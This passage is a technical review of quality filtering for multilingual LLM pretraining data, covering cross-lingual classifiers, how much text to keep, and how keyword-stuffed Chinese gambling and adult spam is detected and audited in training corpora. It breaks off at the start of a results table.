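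The multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa then turns each text into an **embedding**, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, even across languages. A small neural network learns to tell the good examples from the random pages by their embeddings. The embedding covers only the first 512 tokens of a page, so later text doesn't affect the score.

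Messmer and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of documents in Chinese, French and German. Test models trained on about 20 billion tokens of this text matched models trained on 119 billion tokens of unfiltered text. Keeping 10% would have left too little text in Arabic and Danish, so they kept 56% of the Arabic documents and 65% of the Danish ones, and the gains were smaller.

Results depend heavily on the examples used to train the classifier. One of the exam collections, INCLUDE, tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, but its German part consists mostly of questions from driving tests. When the team trained classifiers on INCLUDE alone, language models trained on the filtered text ranked lower, on average across five languages, than those trained on unfiltered text.

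Two of the sources, INCLUDE and a translated version of MMLU, are also benchmarks for language models. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) object in *MuRating* that using them to select pages could let test questions into the training data. Messmer and colleagues had checked for this by removing every French page that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark, and the filtered model's average rank did not change. Copied questions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains. But a classifier trained on exam questions will still favour pages that resemble exam material, which may help a model more on benchmarks than on other tasks.

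### One classifier for many languages

Many languages have too few good examples to train their own classifier. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, therefore trained a single classifier on examples from more than 100 languages. They used up to 100,000 good examples per language and repeated those of small languages up to three times. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens in each of four languages and scored them by average accuracy on a set of benchmarks that differs between languages.

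| Language | Documents kept by classifiers | No classifier | Classifier for that language | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Spanish | 10% | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| French | 10% | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Arabic | 56% | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.6 |

The pooled classifier did better in three of the four languages, but it was also trained on additional kinds of examples, including Wikipedia text. When Turki and colleagues trained a Spanish-only classifier with these examples added, the score rose from 37.5 to 38.0. About half of the Spanish gain therefore came from the new examples and not from the other languages.

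The team also filtered French text with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. The model trained on the resulting data scored 41.5, higher than the model trained on data filtered with the French classifier. Filtering with a classifier trained on five Romance languages other than French led to a score of 40.6. Turki and colleagues take this as evidence that signs of quality carry over between distant languages, though they add that the classifiers may be detecting shared formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles.

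The order of these three results is less certain than it looks. When the team retrained the French classifier on a different random sample of examples, the model's score fell from 40.9 to 40.1, a drop larger than the Nordic classifier's advantage. The experiment shows that a classifier can work on French without French examples, but not that Nordic examples are better than French ones.

The French-only classifier scored a grammatical but meaningless passage about "a bottle of life" at 0.996, while the pooled classifier scored it at 0.02. To see whether this gap was typical, the team generated 10,000 nonsense texts in each of three languages. The pooled classifier's advantage was much smaller in Spanish and absent in Chinese.

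Turki and colleagues also tried to make the classifiers more selective by using, as bad examples, pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the median and the top quarter. They assumed these pages were fluent but not very useful. One was a French primary school's report on a newspaper collection and the enrolment of 118 children. This change raised the score of the model trained on the French-only classifier's selection from 40.9 to 41.7. Benchmarks rarely include questions about village schools, so they cannot measure what a model loses when pages about local life are removed. Quality classifiers can also give low scores to dialects such as African American Language, which a later section covers.

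### English scores as labels for other languages

A third approach uses translation to transfer the scores of English classifiers to other languages. Chen and colleagues started from English pages, while Sabolčec and colleagues started from pages in other languages.

Chen and colleagues compared pages in pairs. Four English rating methods, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, each voted for the better page of a pair. The team then trained a model to give each page a score *s* such that

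P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*ᴮ − *s*ᴬ))

If three of the four methods rank page A higher, the target probability is 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. The team translated the pairs into 17 languages and kept the original votes. Some pairs contained pages in different languages. Others contained two translations of the same page, with a target of 0.5, so that the model would learn to ignore the language.

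Comparing pairs of pages has an advantage over scoring each page separately, because translation may make both pages sound a little worse without changing which is better. Chen and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o rate English texts and their Arabic and Spanish translations. Its scores for single texts often changed after translation, but its preferences between pairs were much more consistent.

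The resulting classifier, MuRater, selected the top 10% of text in each language. Across 18 languages, models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on this text averaged 51.0 on benchmarks, compared with 48.7 for models trained on a random selection with 50% more data. In the 13 languages that FineWeb2-HQ also covers, MuRater averaged 51.8 and FineWeb2-HQ averaged 49.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MuRater works less well on stories and creative writing, because the English methods behind it mostly give high scores to factual text.

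Sabolčec and colleagues built their classifiers as follows:

1. They drew a random 0.1% sample of FineWeb2 pages in its 100 largest languages, about five million documents.
2. The language model Qwen3-32B translated each page into English, with instructions to preserve its style, layout and even its typing errors.
3. The original FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers scored the English translations.
4. A multilingual model made an embedding of each page in its original language.
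5. A small neural network learned to predict the English score from that embedding. The training data also included about a million English pages.
6. The finished network scored pages directly, without translation, and the team kept the top 10% in each language.

So only the training sample needs translation, which took about 750 hours on H100 chips. For DCLM, the network predicts ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) instead of the probability *p*. This spreads out scores near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, but they become −6.9 and −4.6.

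The team chose this direction of translation to keep the variety of real web pages in each language, and because its translation models worked better into English. Chen and colleagues tested both directions with their own method and got the opposite result, scoring 51.0 when starting from English and 50.0 when starting from other languages. The better direction remains unclear because the two groups used different translators, classifiers and training data, and Sabolčec and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with MuRater.

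### Results at three model sizes

Sabolčec and colleagues tested their adapted classifiers on models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on nine groups of benchmarks.

| Method of selection | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.5 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| FineWeb2-HQ, one classifier per language | 40.9 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Pooled classifier | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 |
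| Adapted FineWeb-Edu | 41.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| Adapted DCLM | 40.9 | 45.3 | 53.4 |

The best classifier's lead over no classifier shrinks from 2.9 points for the smallest models to 1.3 at 3B and 0.6 at 8B. The selected data also made up a smaller share of the larger models' training, so the shrinking lead does not show that filtering matters less for them. The team trained the smallest models entirely on the selected data, but used it only for the last 50 billion of 250 billion tokens at 3B and the last 63 billion of about 9.6 trillion, or 0.7%, at 8B. A gain of 0.6 points from such a small share is notable if it is real.

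At each size, the four classifiers score within about half a point of each other. Turki and colleagues found that a new sample of classifier examples could change a French score by 0.8 points and an Arabic one by 0.3. Averages over many languages are probably steadier, but differences of a few tenths are still weak evidence of which classifier is best. There is better evidence that using a classifier helps, since that advantage appears at all three sizes and, at 1B, is several times larger than the differences between classifiers.

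The number of languages in the classifier's training data mattered little. At 1B, a version of the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier trained only on English scored 40.8, compared with 41.2 after the team added five languages, 40.8 with ten and 41.4 with twenty. Seto and colleagues had also trained a classifier on English labels alone, and using it to select French pages raised a French model's score from 51.6 to 54.2.

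For languages outside the 100 in the sample, Sabolčec and colleagues compared their classifier's scores with those of three language models given the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The scores were positively correlated in almost every case, but the language models may process these languages poorly, so agreement with them is weak evidence of accuracy. The classifier also tended to give these languages lower scores. A single score threshold would therefore remove more of their text, which is a reason to keep a fixed share of the text in each language instead.

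### Tests of regional and cultural knowledge

A classifier that applies English standards might remove text about places and customs that English pages rarely discuss. To test this, Sabolčec and colleagues compared 8B models whose final phase of training used data selected by different classifiers. They evaluated the models on the easier version of CulturalBench, a set of questions about the cultures of different countries.

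| Model | China | Japan | France | Brazil | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final phase | 49.2 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 40.0 | 57.6 |
| Pooled classifier | 54.2 | 79.3 | 64.3 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu, all languages | 57.6 | 71.7 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 61.6 |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu, English only | 52.5 | 73.6 | 57.1 | 36.0 | 59.3 |

The classifier trained only on English came last of the three. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting a classifier to many languages does not in itself introduce cultural bias, as long as the English classifier and the embeddings are unbiased.

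The scores for single countries are too uncertain to support any conclusion. All four Chinese scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 59 (29, 32, 34 and 31). If the test had 59 questions on China, the five-point gap between the two adapted classifiers would come from three questions. A score of 55% on 59 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a repeat with similar questions could easily reverse the order. The Japanese scores similarly fit a set of 53 questions, with the English-only version ahead by one correct answer.

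The overall gap of 2.3 points is more informative but still uncertain. If the whole test had 1,500 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores near 60% would be about 1.8 points. The true error would be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but variation between training runs would add to it. English-only training could plausibly reduce cultural knowledge, and a few repeated runs would be a good way to check.

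The comparison also lacks a model whose final phase used unfiltered text, so it can show a difference between classifiers but not whether quality filtering itself reduces cultural knowledge. Scores on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, showed no sign of such a loss. The 8B model trained on unfiltered text scored 38.0, and those trained with the adapted classifiers scored 38.2 and 38.6. The model trained with the pooled classifier also scored 38.6, but INCLUDE questions were among that classifier's good examples, which may have helped.

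### How much text to keep

DCLM kept the top 10% of English documents, and most of the multilingual projects copied that figure. English has so much web text that a tenth is plenty. In a language with less web text, a strict filter may leave so little that the model has to be trained on the same pages several times.

Turki and colleagues found that keeping 10% was too strict for their pooled classifier in French. Keeping 15% raised the French score from 40.6 to 42.1, a larger change than the 0.8 points they had seen from resampling examples. The Spanish score rose from 38.6 to 39.0. Messmer and colleagues found a slight advantage for 10% over 15% with their separate classifiers for Chinese, French and German, so the best share to keep seems to depend on the classifier as well as the language.

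Turki and colleagues tested much stricter filtering on Arabic text. They kept 20% of the text and repeated it five times, or kept 10% and repeated it ten times.

| Documents kept | Arabic classifier | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| 20% | 36.5 | 37.1 |
| 10% | 36.6 | 37.0 |

With no classifier, the score was 37.1. Strict filtering thus removed most of the text and brought no benefit.

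A study of German suggests the opposite. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) built three classifiers for the German part of FineWeb2, one each for coherent, informative and educational text. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller selections as needed.

| Selection | Documents kept | Passes over the text | Average score |
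|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 26% | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 61%, then a sample | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 9% | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 6% | 3 | 38.6 |
| All three | 5% | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| FineWeb2-HQ method | 9% | 2.9 | 37.3 |
| Aleph Alpha's filter | 14% | 4.8 | 33.1 |

In models with one billion parameters, the strictest selection performed best, and its lead over random pages grew slightly, to 5.1 points. When training was doubled to 200 billion tokens, the models went through the selected text about seven times and continued to improve. Models that started with random pages and switched to the best ones halfway scored 37.6, lower than models trained on the best pages throughout.

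Too much repetition is one possible reason for the Arabic result. In French, Seto and colleagues found that keeping only the top 5% of one corpus meant repeating text until performance levelled off. But repetition alone does not explain the difference between Arabic and German, because the German models still gained at seven passes while the Arabic ones did poorly at five. The amount of distinct text was also similar. Messmer and colleagues estimated that 56% of the Arabic documents held about 70 billion tokens, so 20% would hold about 25 billion, close to the 28 billion in the strictest German selection.

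The quality of the classifiers probably matters more. In the tests by Turki and colleagues, the Arabic classifier did no better than random selection even at 56%. If a classifier ranks pages poorly, a stricter threshold mainly throws away variety. One possible cause is the classifier's training data. Messmer and colleagues had to discard 37% of the Arabic samples in the largest Aya collection because they contained unrecognisable characters. Similarly, in the German study, text from a filter by the company Aleph Alpha did worse than random pages, which Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute to the weaker models that produced the filter's labels. The filter's documents were also short, averaging about 300 tokens, compared with 1,150 in the strictest selection.

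The Arabic benchmarks may have hidden part of any benefit. On one with three answer choices, every model scored between 33% and 34%, about the same as guessing. Including such tests in the average makes real differences look smaller. By contrast, Aynetdinov and colleagues had retranslated most of their German benchmarks to remove errors that made the older versions unreliable.

These explanations are untested because neither team applied the same kind of classifier to both languages. For now, the German result is good evidence for strict filtering in a language with a lot of text and a classifier that has been shown to work. Aynetdinov and colleagues caution that smaller languages and larger models may behave differently.

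### Data quality in bilingual models

Models trained on two languages often do worse in one of them than a model trained on that language alone. Seto and colleagues, at Apple, asked how much of this gap comes from differences in data quality. They first trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English and French pages from mC4 and tested them on six sets of common-sense and science questions.

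| Training data | English score | French score |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 56.3 | 40.8 |
| French only | 45.9 | 49.0 |
| Half English, half French | 53.5 | 49.6 |

The bilingual model lost almost three points in English and gained slightly in French. To separate language from quality, the team then translated FineWeb-Edu and English mC4 into French, so that the same content was available in both languages. FineWeb-Edu served as the high-quality text and English mC4 as the low-quality text.

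With high-quality text in both languages, the bilingual model came within one point of the monolingual one. A model trained on mixed-quality text in a single language also lost less than a point. English performance fell by about two points when the two languages also differed in quality, and it fell further when the text in both was low quality. After 30,000 training steps instead of 200,000, the bilingual model with high-quality text was still 2 to 2.5 points behind in English.

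Poor data therefore explains much of the performance lost by adding a second language, but not why models score lower in the second language than in the first. One bilingual model trained on FineWeb-Edu in English and a French translation of it scored 61.9 in English and 54.2 in French. A model trained only on the translated French text scored 54.3, so sharing capacity with English does not explain the gap either. Part of the gap may come from the French tests, which are translations and can contain errors.

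Selecting better French pages narrowed the gap between a bilingual model's English and French scores from 6.6 points to 5.6. With ordinary FineWeb2 pages as the French half of its training data, the model scored 60.3 in English and 53.7 in French. With the best 10% of those pages, as selected by the team's English-trained classifier, it scored 61.1 and 55.5.

Messmer and colleagues found a similar benefit in a model trained on five languages. It did worse than single-language models when the training text was unfiltered, but better in every language except Chinese when the text was filtered.

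Seto and colleagues also found a limit to translated data in Chinese. They compared an educational selection of native Chinese pages with Chinese translations of FineWeb-Edu, and tested the models on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU that includes questions specific to China. The model trained on native pages did best. A bilingual model trained on those pages and their English translations scored about one point lower, but still higher than a model trained only on the translated FineWeb-Edu pages. Both collections had passed through the same kind of educational filter, so the gap is probably because the English pages contained less of the material CMMLU covers.

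## Keyword-stuffed spam and how filters try to catch it

Developers of quality classifiers mostly describe good text and leave spam undefined, but search engines have to define it directly. Google's spam policies describe spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating search systems into showing content prominently. That definition depends on the publisher's purpose, which a filter for training text has to infer from the words because it usually has only the page and its address.

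### The main forms and why they pay

A **keyword-stuffed page** repeats search terms, or lists towns or phone numbers, to rank higher in search results. Search engines use the words on a page to judge its relevance. *The Ever-Changing Labyrinth* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2016) explains that a spammer can therefore repeat one term to rank higher for it, or add many popular terms to appear in unrelated searches. When Google began to penalise heavy repetition, spammers turned to **spinning**, in which software rewrites a text in similar words so that each copy looks different.

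A **doorway page** ranks for a narrow search and passes the visitor on to another site. Reaching the top of the results is much easier for "socks with dogs on them" than for "socks", and rare searches like this can make up 70% of a search engine's traffic. Du and colleagues studied the "spider pool" (蜘蛛池), a Chinese system for exploiting these searches. The operator buys cheap domains, some for $0.99, and sets them up so that any invented subdomain leads to a live page with freshly generated text. Links carry a search engine's crawler from one such page to the next, and on to the sites of paying customers. The team bought a 14-day campaign to see how the service worked, then scanned 13.5 million domains and found 458,000 that belonged to spider pools. A crawler that collects training text also follows links, so it could get caught in a spider pool too.

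Publishers can also hide the keywords, for example in white text on a white background or at a font size of zero. **Hidden text** can improve a page's rank without putting off visitors, but a program that extracts text from HTML without displaying the page may collect the hidden words too. Yang, Du and colleagues found in *Mingling of Clear and Muddy Water* that their own extraction step collected hidden text.

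New sites rank poorly because they have no reputation, so spammers have a reason to hijack old ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Promotional Website Defacements in Black Hat SEO Campaigns*, monitored more than 7,000 commercial Chinese websites for five months and found injected promotions on 11% of them. Intruders favour the page title and metadata, which affect search rank but which owners rarely notice. The practice is also common in Indonesia. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) studied a sample of Indonesian sites hijacked for gambling and found the word "slot" on 95.2% of them, including 715 times on a single page.

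Some spammers exploit a site's reputation without hacking it. On many websites, the search results page repeats the query in its title, even when there are no results. A spammer searches a university's site for a phrase that joins a popular term, such as the name of a Macao casino, to the address of a gambling site. The spammer then posts links to the results page elsewhere so that search engines will index it. Working with the Chinese search engine Baidu, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Into the Dark*, 2024) found 3.2 million such pages on 10,209 sites. About 77% advertised adult services, and the pages reached at least six million users in four days.

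Much of this spam is in Chinese. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) covers similar planted messages in 97 languages, and 88% of the messages were in Chinese. The largest categories were sex services (25%), gambling (24%) and fake certificates (23%). These figures count messages, and a single campaign can produce many. The Chinese share is high partly because mainland China bans gambling and pornography. Businesses that sell them cannot advertise openly, so they pay specialists to manipulate search results.

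### Address blocklists

The test that needs the least compute compares a page's address with a list of known bad sites. FineWeb2 inherits FineWeb's blocklist, which targets adult content. Most Chinese search spam may fall outside that scope. Of the 82,061 spam domains that Yang, Du and colleagues found, 78,079 promoted gambling and the rest promoted pornography.

A blocklist of gambling sites would help, but it would work poorly against spider pools, whose operators can replace a domain for a dollar. Blocking a hijacked university site would also remove its real pages. Copied sites can escape a blocklist too. Qurium's *Hundreds of sites cloned to promote a Chinese gambling network* describes an investigation that began when the Philippine news outlet MindaNews found a copy of its own website at an unfamiliar address. The copy kept the original design, with all the articles translated into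 Chinese.

### Repetition ratios

The obvious sign of keyword stuffing is repetition. *AQL-Lite* (Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane, 2026) gives a full set of thresholds for Arabic web pages, whose stated targets include search spam. At least 30% of a page's words must be distinct, and no more than 40% of its four-word sequences may be repeats. Stop words must make up between 15% and 45% of the text, and no character may occur more than ten times in a row.

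Here is an invented Chinese keyword list to test some of these rules on:

北京在线彩票投注平台 上海在线彩票投注平台 广州在线彩票投注平台 深圳在线彩票投注平台 成都在线彩票投注平台 武汉在线彩票投注平台 杭州在线彩票投注平台 南京在线彩票投注平台 西安在线彩票投注平台 重庆在线彩票投注平台

Each phrase is the name of a city followed by "online lottery betting platform". Splitting the text at spaces gives ten different "words". A Chinese word splitter gives five words per phrase, such as 北京 / 在线 / 彩票 / 投注 / 平台, for a total of fifty. The last column gives approximate results for the paragraph about bicycle chains in the section on text rules.

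| Rule | List, split at spaces | List, split into words | Bicycle paragraph, split into words |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 words | 10: fails | 50: passes | 68: passes |
| At least 30% distinct words | 100%: passes | 14 of 50, or 28%: fails | 85%: passes |
| At most 40% repeated four-word sequences | 0 of 7: passes | 10 of 47, or 21%: passes | 0%: passes |
| 15–45% stop words | 0%: fails | 0%: fails | 30%: passes |

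When the program splits the list at spaces, the list passes both repetition rules. It fails only the length and stop-word rules, which the bicycle paragraph would also fail if split the same way. Splitting both texts into actual words exposes the list's repetition, which distinguishes it from the paragraph.

The result for four-word sequences depends on how the program counts. Only one sequence, "online lottery betting platform", recurs, and its ten occurrences are 21% of all the sequences. But those occurrences contain 40 of the 50 words, so a program that measured the share of *words* inside repeated sequences would get 80%, and the list would fail. A published threshold is therefore of little use without the exact formula.

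The share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer, because ordinary words recur, so a 30% threshold is stricter for a long report than for a short advertisement. A spammer can also pass all four rules by surrounding a keyword list with enough normal prose.

### Perplexity and near-duplicate removal

A list of search terms looks nothing like Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia should give it a high perplexity. Mixing in normal text weakens this test. Suppose a page has 900 words of copied news and 100 words of spam, and that the two parts would have perplexities of 50 and 5,000 if scored separately. Because perplexity is a geometric average over words, the score for the whole page is

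50^0.9 · 5,000^0.1 ≈ 79

That score is much closer to the news score than to the spam score. Some spam pages copy text from the source that the filter uses as its example of good writing. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), a study of subdomains that attackers had taken over on cloud platforms, found that most of the doorway pages were about gambling and included Wikipedia text on the subject.

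Near-duplicate removal works well on spam that comes from a rigid template if the copies are close enough. Penedo and colleagues run it across each whole language in FineWeb2, using their word splitters to form the five-word sequences. In the invented list, every sequence of five words contains the name of a city. A second page listing ten other cities would match it in four-fifths of its words but in none of its five-word sequences, so MinHash would not pair the two pages. If the second page instead listed the same ten cities in a different order, the pages would still share at least 84% of their sequences, and the chance of a match would be about 98% or higher.

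The method can also remove the wrong page. If a spammer copies a 900-word article and adds 50 words of spam at each end, the copy and the original share about 90% of their sequences. The filter will almost certainly match them and keep only one. Boukhalfa and colleagues choose which copy to keep partly by a quality score, which should favour the original if the scoring model detects the spam. A pipeline that picks at random would keep the spammed copy half the time.

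Google's policies now also cover pages that people mass-produce with generative AI to rank higher in search results. These pages can be fluent, free of repetition and different from one another, so none of the tests described so far would reliably catch them.

### A news page with one gambling term 67 times

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a Chinese news page in the mC4 corpus with a timestamp from October 2019. Most of the page is ordinary text, but the beginning and end are full of gambling terms, and the name of one lottery game, 大发快三, appears 67 times. The ordinary text probably explains how the page got into mC4, which requires a page to have three lines of at least 200 characters.

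Repetition rules might not catch it. Suppose the page consisted of 1,000 words of ordinary text, 500 of them distinct, and the 67 copies of 大发快三, each counted as one word. Then 501 of the page's 1,067 words would be distinct, or 47%, which is above the Arabic threshold of 30%. For the spam alone, the figure would be one distinct word out of 67, or 1.5%.

A developer who detects the spam can drop the whole page or cut the affected lines. Dropping the page is simple and removes all the spam, but also removes the reporting. Cutting lines works well here because the spam sits in blocks at the start and end of the page. It works less well when an intruder has inserted terms mid-sentence, because a line that contains a term only once has no unusual repetition.

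Whether to drop a spam page or cut out only the spam depends on where the normal text came from. An article on a hijacked news site may be original and worth saving, but one on a spammer's own site is probably a copy. Yang, Du and colleagues found 771 spam pages built from the official web page of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and text from education sites was the most common disguise. Dropping a copy loses nothing if the original is also in the crawl. Cutting the spam out of a copy removes the evidence that a spammer made the page, and the remaining text may pass every later filter.

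It is unclear which kind of page the mC4 example was. Removing near-duplicates after the cut would resolve many such cases, because a cleaned copy would closely match its original, while an article that appeared nowhere else would stay in the dataset.

### Spam classifiers since PanGu-α

A trained classifier can combine many weak signs of spam. An early Chinese example comes from Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, a report on a language model with up to 200 billion parameters that the team trained on Huawei's Ascend processors. They began with about 80 terabytes of raw text and ended with 1.1. For Common Crawl pages, the main steps against spam and other unwanted text were:

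1. Rules removed any document that had fewer than 150 characters or was less than 60% Chinese.
2. A list of keywords identified advertisements, and the team dropped the documents that contained them.
3. A second list held 724 sensitive words. A document was allowed up to three of them.
4. A fastText classifier separated spam from good text. Its bad examples were 10,000 junk documents that people had picked by hand from Common Crawl, and its good examples came from a high-quality Chinese corpus.
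5. A further classifier scored general quality, following the method of OpenAI's GPT-3.

The third step allows three sensitive words, so it is less strict than C4's rule, which removes a page for one listed word. The spam classifier needed only a modest amount of labelling and was fast enough to run on a whole crawl. But it was trained on the spam of its time, and fastText averages its evidence over all the words in a document, so copied prose dilutes the spam much as it does for perplexity.

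Yang, Du and colleagues designed a system for pages that mix ordinary and illegal content. One classifier estimates the probability that a page promotes gambling or pornography. They trained it on 100,000 normal pages and 30,000 illegal ones that Baidu had labelled. A second classifier, trained on 740,000 news articles, identifies ordinary topics such as sport or finance. The system flags a page as search spam if the first classifier gives a probability of at least 50% and the second assigns a normal topic with high confidence. A page that is half about school admissions and half about betting would trigger both classifiers.

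Two researchers checked 2,000 of the flagged pages and agreed that 98.35% had been flagged correctly. The team did not have a complete set of labelled pages, so it could not measure how much spam the system missed. The classifiers depend on Chinese training data, although the team expects the method to work in other languages.

Developers of recent pipelines for training text mostly rely on better sources or, as in the multilingual HPLT, on general quality scores, rather than checking for clashing topics. In their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues describe how developers cleaned eleven corpora with Chinese text, and they mention no such check for any of them.

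| Corpus | Year | Main defences against poor text |
|---|---|---|
| ChineseWebText | 2023 | Rules, deduplication and a quality score from BERT, a small language model; a cleaner subset keeps scores above 90 |
| SkyPile | 2023 | Deduplication and filters for sensitive and low-quality text, using tools such as fastText and BERT |
| CCI3-HQ | 2024 | Trusted Chinese websites, then two stages of filtering |

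General quality scores remove some spam. In ChineseWebText, gambling terms make up 0.22% of long Chinese tokens in the full corpus and 0.02% in the cleaner subset, but adult-content terms make up 0.05% in both.

The Arabic pipeline of Boukhalfa and colleagues combines the approaches. After the repetition rules and a list of banned keywords, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 scores each document for quality and for six kinds of risk, such as sexual content and hate. There is no separate score for spam, so a gambling page that passes the rules is removed only if it scores badly on quality or one of those risks. The pipeline reduced 885 billion tokens to 215 billion. When the team continued training an existing model on one billion tokens of the result, the model's average on four Arabic benchmarks was 3.51 points higher than after training on the same amount of raw web text, which brought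 no improvement over the original model. The comparison supports careful cleaning, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from removing spam, because the pipeline also removed dialect text, duplicates and other material.

### Terms made of innocent parts

Keyword lists remain attractive because they are fast and easy to inspect, but choosing the entries is difficult. For example, 菲律宾 means "Philippines" and 申博 can mean "apply for a PhD", but together they form 菲律宾申博, the name of an online gambling brand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that mainstream Chinese internet services redirect searches for the brand to results about doctoral applications in the Philippines.

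A filter that bans 申博 will remove advice for future doctoral students, but one that bans only the full name will miss 申博太阳城 ("Shenbo Sun City"), another gambling term in the 2026 audit. Banning the full name could also remove legitimate pages, since an education agency could plausibly write the same five characters in a headline about studying in the Philippines.

Zhang and colleagues released a dataset that helps in choosing which strings to ban. It arranges 630,684 Chinese tokens into 92,972 trees, each with a short string at the root and longer strings that contain it as branches. If every string in a tree belongs to the same kind of spam, a filter can ban the root and catch all the variants. If the tree also contains normal terms, the filter needs to match the longer strings or use context.

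Terms in other languages also vary in how ambiguous they are. *Just Dork and Crawl* tested nine gambling keywords on Indonesian websites and found that some were prone to false alarms. But "gacor", "maxwin" and "togel" produced none that the researchers could see, even though "gacor" appeared on 89% of the hijacked sites. Specialised slang like this works better in a keyword list than everyday words do.

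Spammers also disguise their terms. Yang, Wang and colleagues note that spammers tend to replace a character with one that looks or sounds similar, so that customers can still understand the advertisement. The researchers' system restores the usual characters before checking the text. On hijacked Chinese pages, it found more than 99% of the injected promotions, and about 89% of its detections were correct.

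Conversion of this kind cannot add brand names newer than the list. Gambling brands come and go quickly, while general words such as 娱乐城 ("casino") persist, so the most specific entries in an old list gradually go out of date. Adding more general words would restore coverage but also wrongly flag more news reports, novels and travel pages.

One alternative is to rebuild the list regularly by applying the tokenizer method of Zhang and colleagues to fresh text, since it finds frequent phrases, including new ones. A language model then categorizes each phrase using web search results. Its categories matched expert labels 97.3% of the time, and between 96.3% and 96.8% when the team used Baidu or Google searches from other countries. The search results supply context that the characters lack. For example, a search for 菲律宾申博 can return betting sites. Because only common phrases become tokens, the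 method will find a brand that spammers have pasted across thousands of pages sooner than a new one.

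## How much spam remains in Chinese training corpora

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues used their tokenizer method to audit the Chinese text in eleven open corpora and six yearly snapshots of Common Crawl. The "pollution" figures they report range from 0.50% to 83.38% across the corpora and reach 79.52% in the February 2026 snapshot. These percentages are not shares of pages or of all text.

### The four steps of the audit

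1. **Sample.** A program reads documents from the start of the corpus and stops when it has enough.
2. **Train and count.** The team trains a new BPE tokenizer on the sample and counts how often each token occurs in it.
3. **Label.** A program searches the web for each token. The language model GLM-4-32B, fine-tuned for the task, reads the results and puts the token in one of six categories.
4. **Add up.** For each category, the team adds up the occurrences of its tokens and divides by the total for all six.

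The percentages cover only **long Chinese tokens**, which have at least three Chinese characters. Tokens in five of the six categories are **polluted tokens**, and the sixth category is normal content.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Open or hidden sexual references | 老司机 ("old driver"), someone who shares adult material |
| Gambling | Betting sites and lotteries | 威尼斯人 ("Venetian"), a casino |
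| Gaming | Online games, especially unofficial services | 王者荣耀 ("Honor of Kings") |
| Video | Streaming sites and their standard phrases | 在线观看 ("watch online") |
| Anomalous | Odd or meaningless phrases | 自己的小 ("one's own little") |

The categories and the hand-labelled tokens that the team used to train GLM-4-32B come from the group's 2025 paper on the vocabularies of language models. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to search Google for any token whose meaning was unclear. If at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling, the token went in that category.

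To test the sampling step, the team compared small samples with a much larger body of Common Crawl text. A 0.25% sample recovered 77% of the tokens found in the full text. The missing tokens were mostly rare, so the estimated category shares had a relative error of only 4.25%, which would put the estimate for a true share of 20% within about one percentage point. Using the sample also made the work 148 times faster and cut memory use by a factor of 36.

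Reading from the start of the data could give a biased sample if the documents are in a meaningful order. On Common Crawl, the team found almost no difference. The category error was 2.57% for a sample read from the start and 2.65% for a random one. The random sample took 29 minutes to draw, while the sample read from the start took 77 seconds.

That result may not hold for every corpus. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025, *HPLT 3.0*) grouped the documents in each language by quality score and sorted each group before releasing the corpus. The audit used 0.19% of HPLT's Chinese text, the smallest share for any corpus. A sample that small could contain only the best or only the worst documents if it was read from the start of a sorted file. The error estimates for the eleven corpora, all below 4%, do not cover this risk because the audit team derived them from the Common Crawl test.

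### What the percentages measure

Long tokens are a small and unusual part of Chinese text. Most words in the earlier paragraph about bicycle chains have one or two characters, but the invented lottery list repeats the eight-character phrase 在线彩票投注平台, which BPE could merge into a single token. Spam therefore produces far more long tokens than ordinary prose of the same length.

Suppose a crawl has 100 pages, 10 of them spam. Each ordinary page contains 10 long tokens, and each spam page contains 90, all of them polluted. The 90 ordinary pages then contain 900 long tokens in total, and so do the 10 spam pages. The audit would report 50% pollution, although only 10% of the pages are spam.

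The labels are also broad. A film site's "watch online" button counts as pollution even if the site is legitimate, and so does every mention of Honor of Kings, one of China's most popular games. Each token has one label for all its occurrences, so 老司机 counts as adult content even in an article about experienced drivers.

### Results for the eleven corpora

The table gives each category's percentage of long Chinese tokens.

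| Corpus | All polluted | Adult | Gambling | Gaming | Video | Anomalous |
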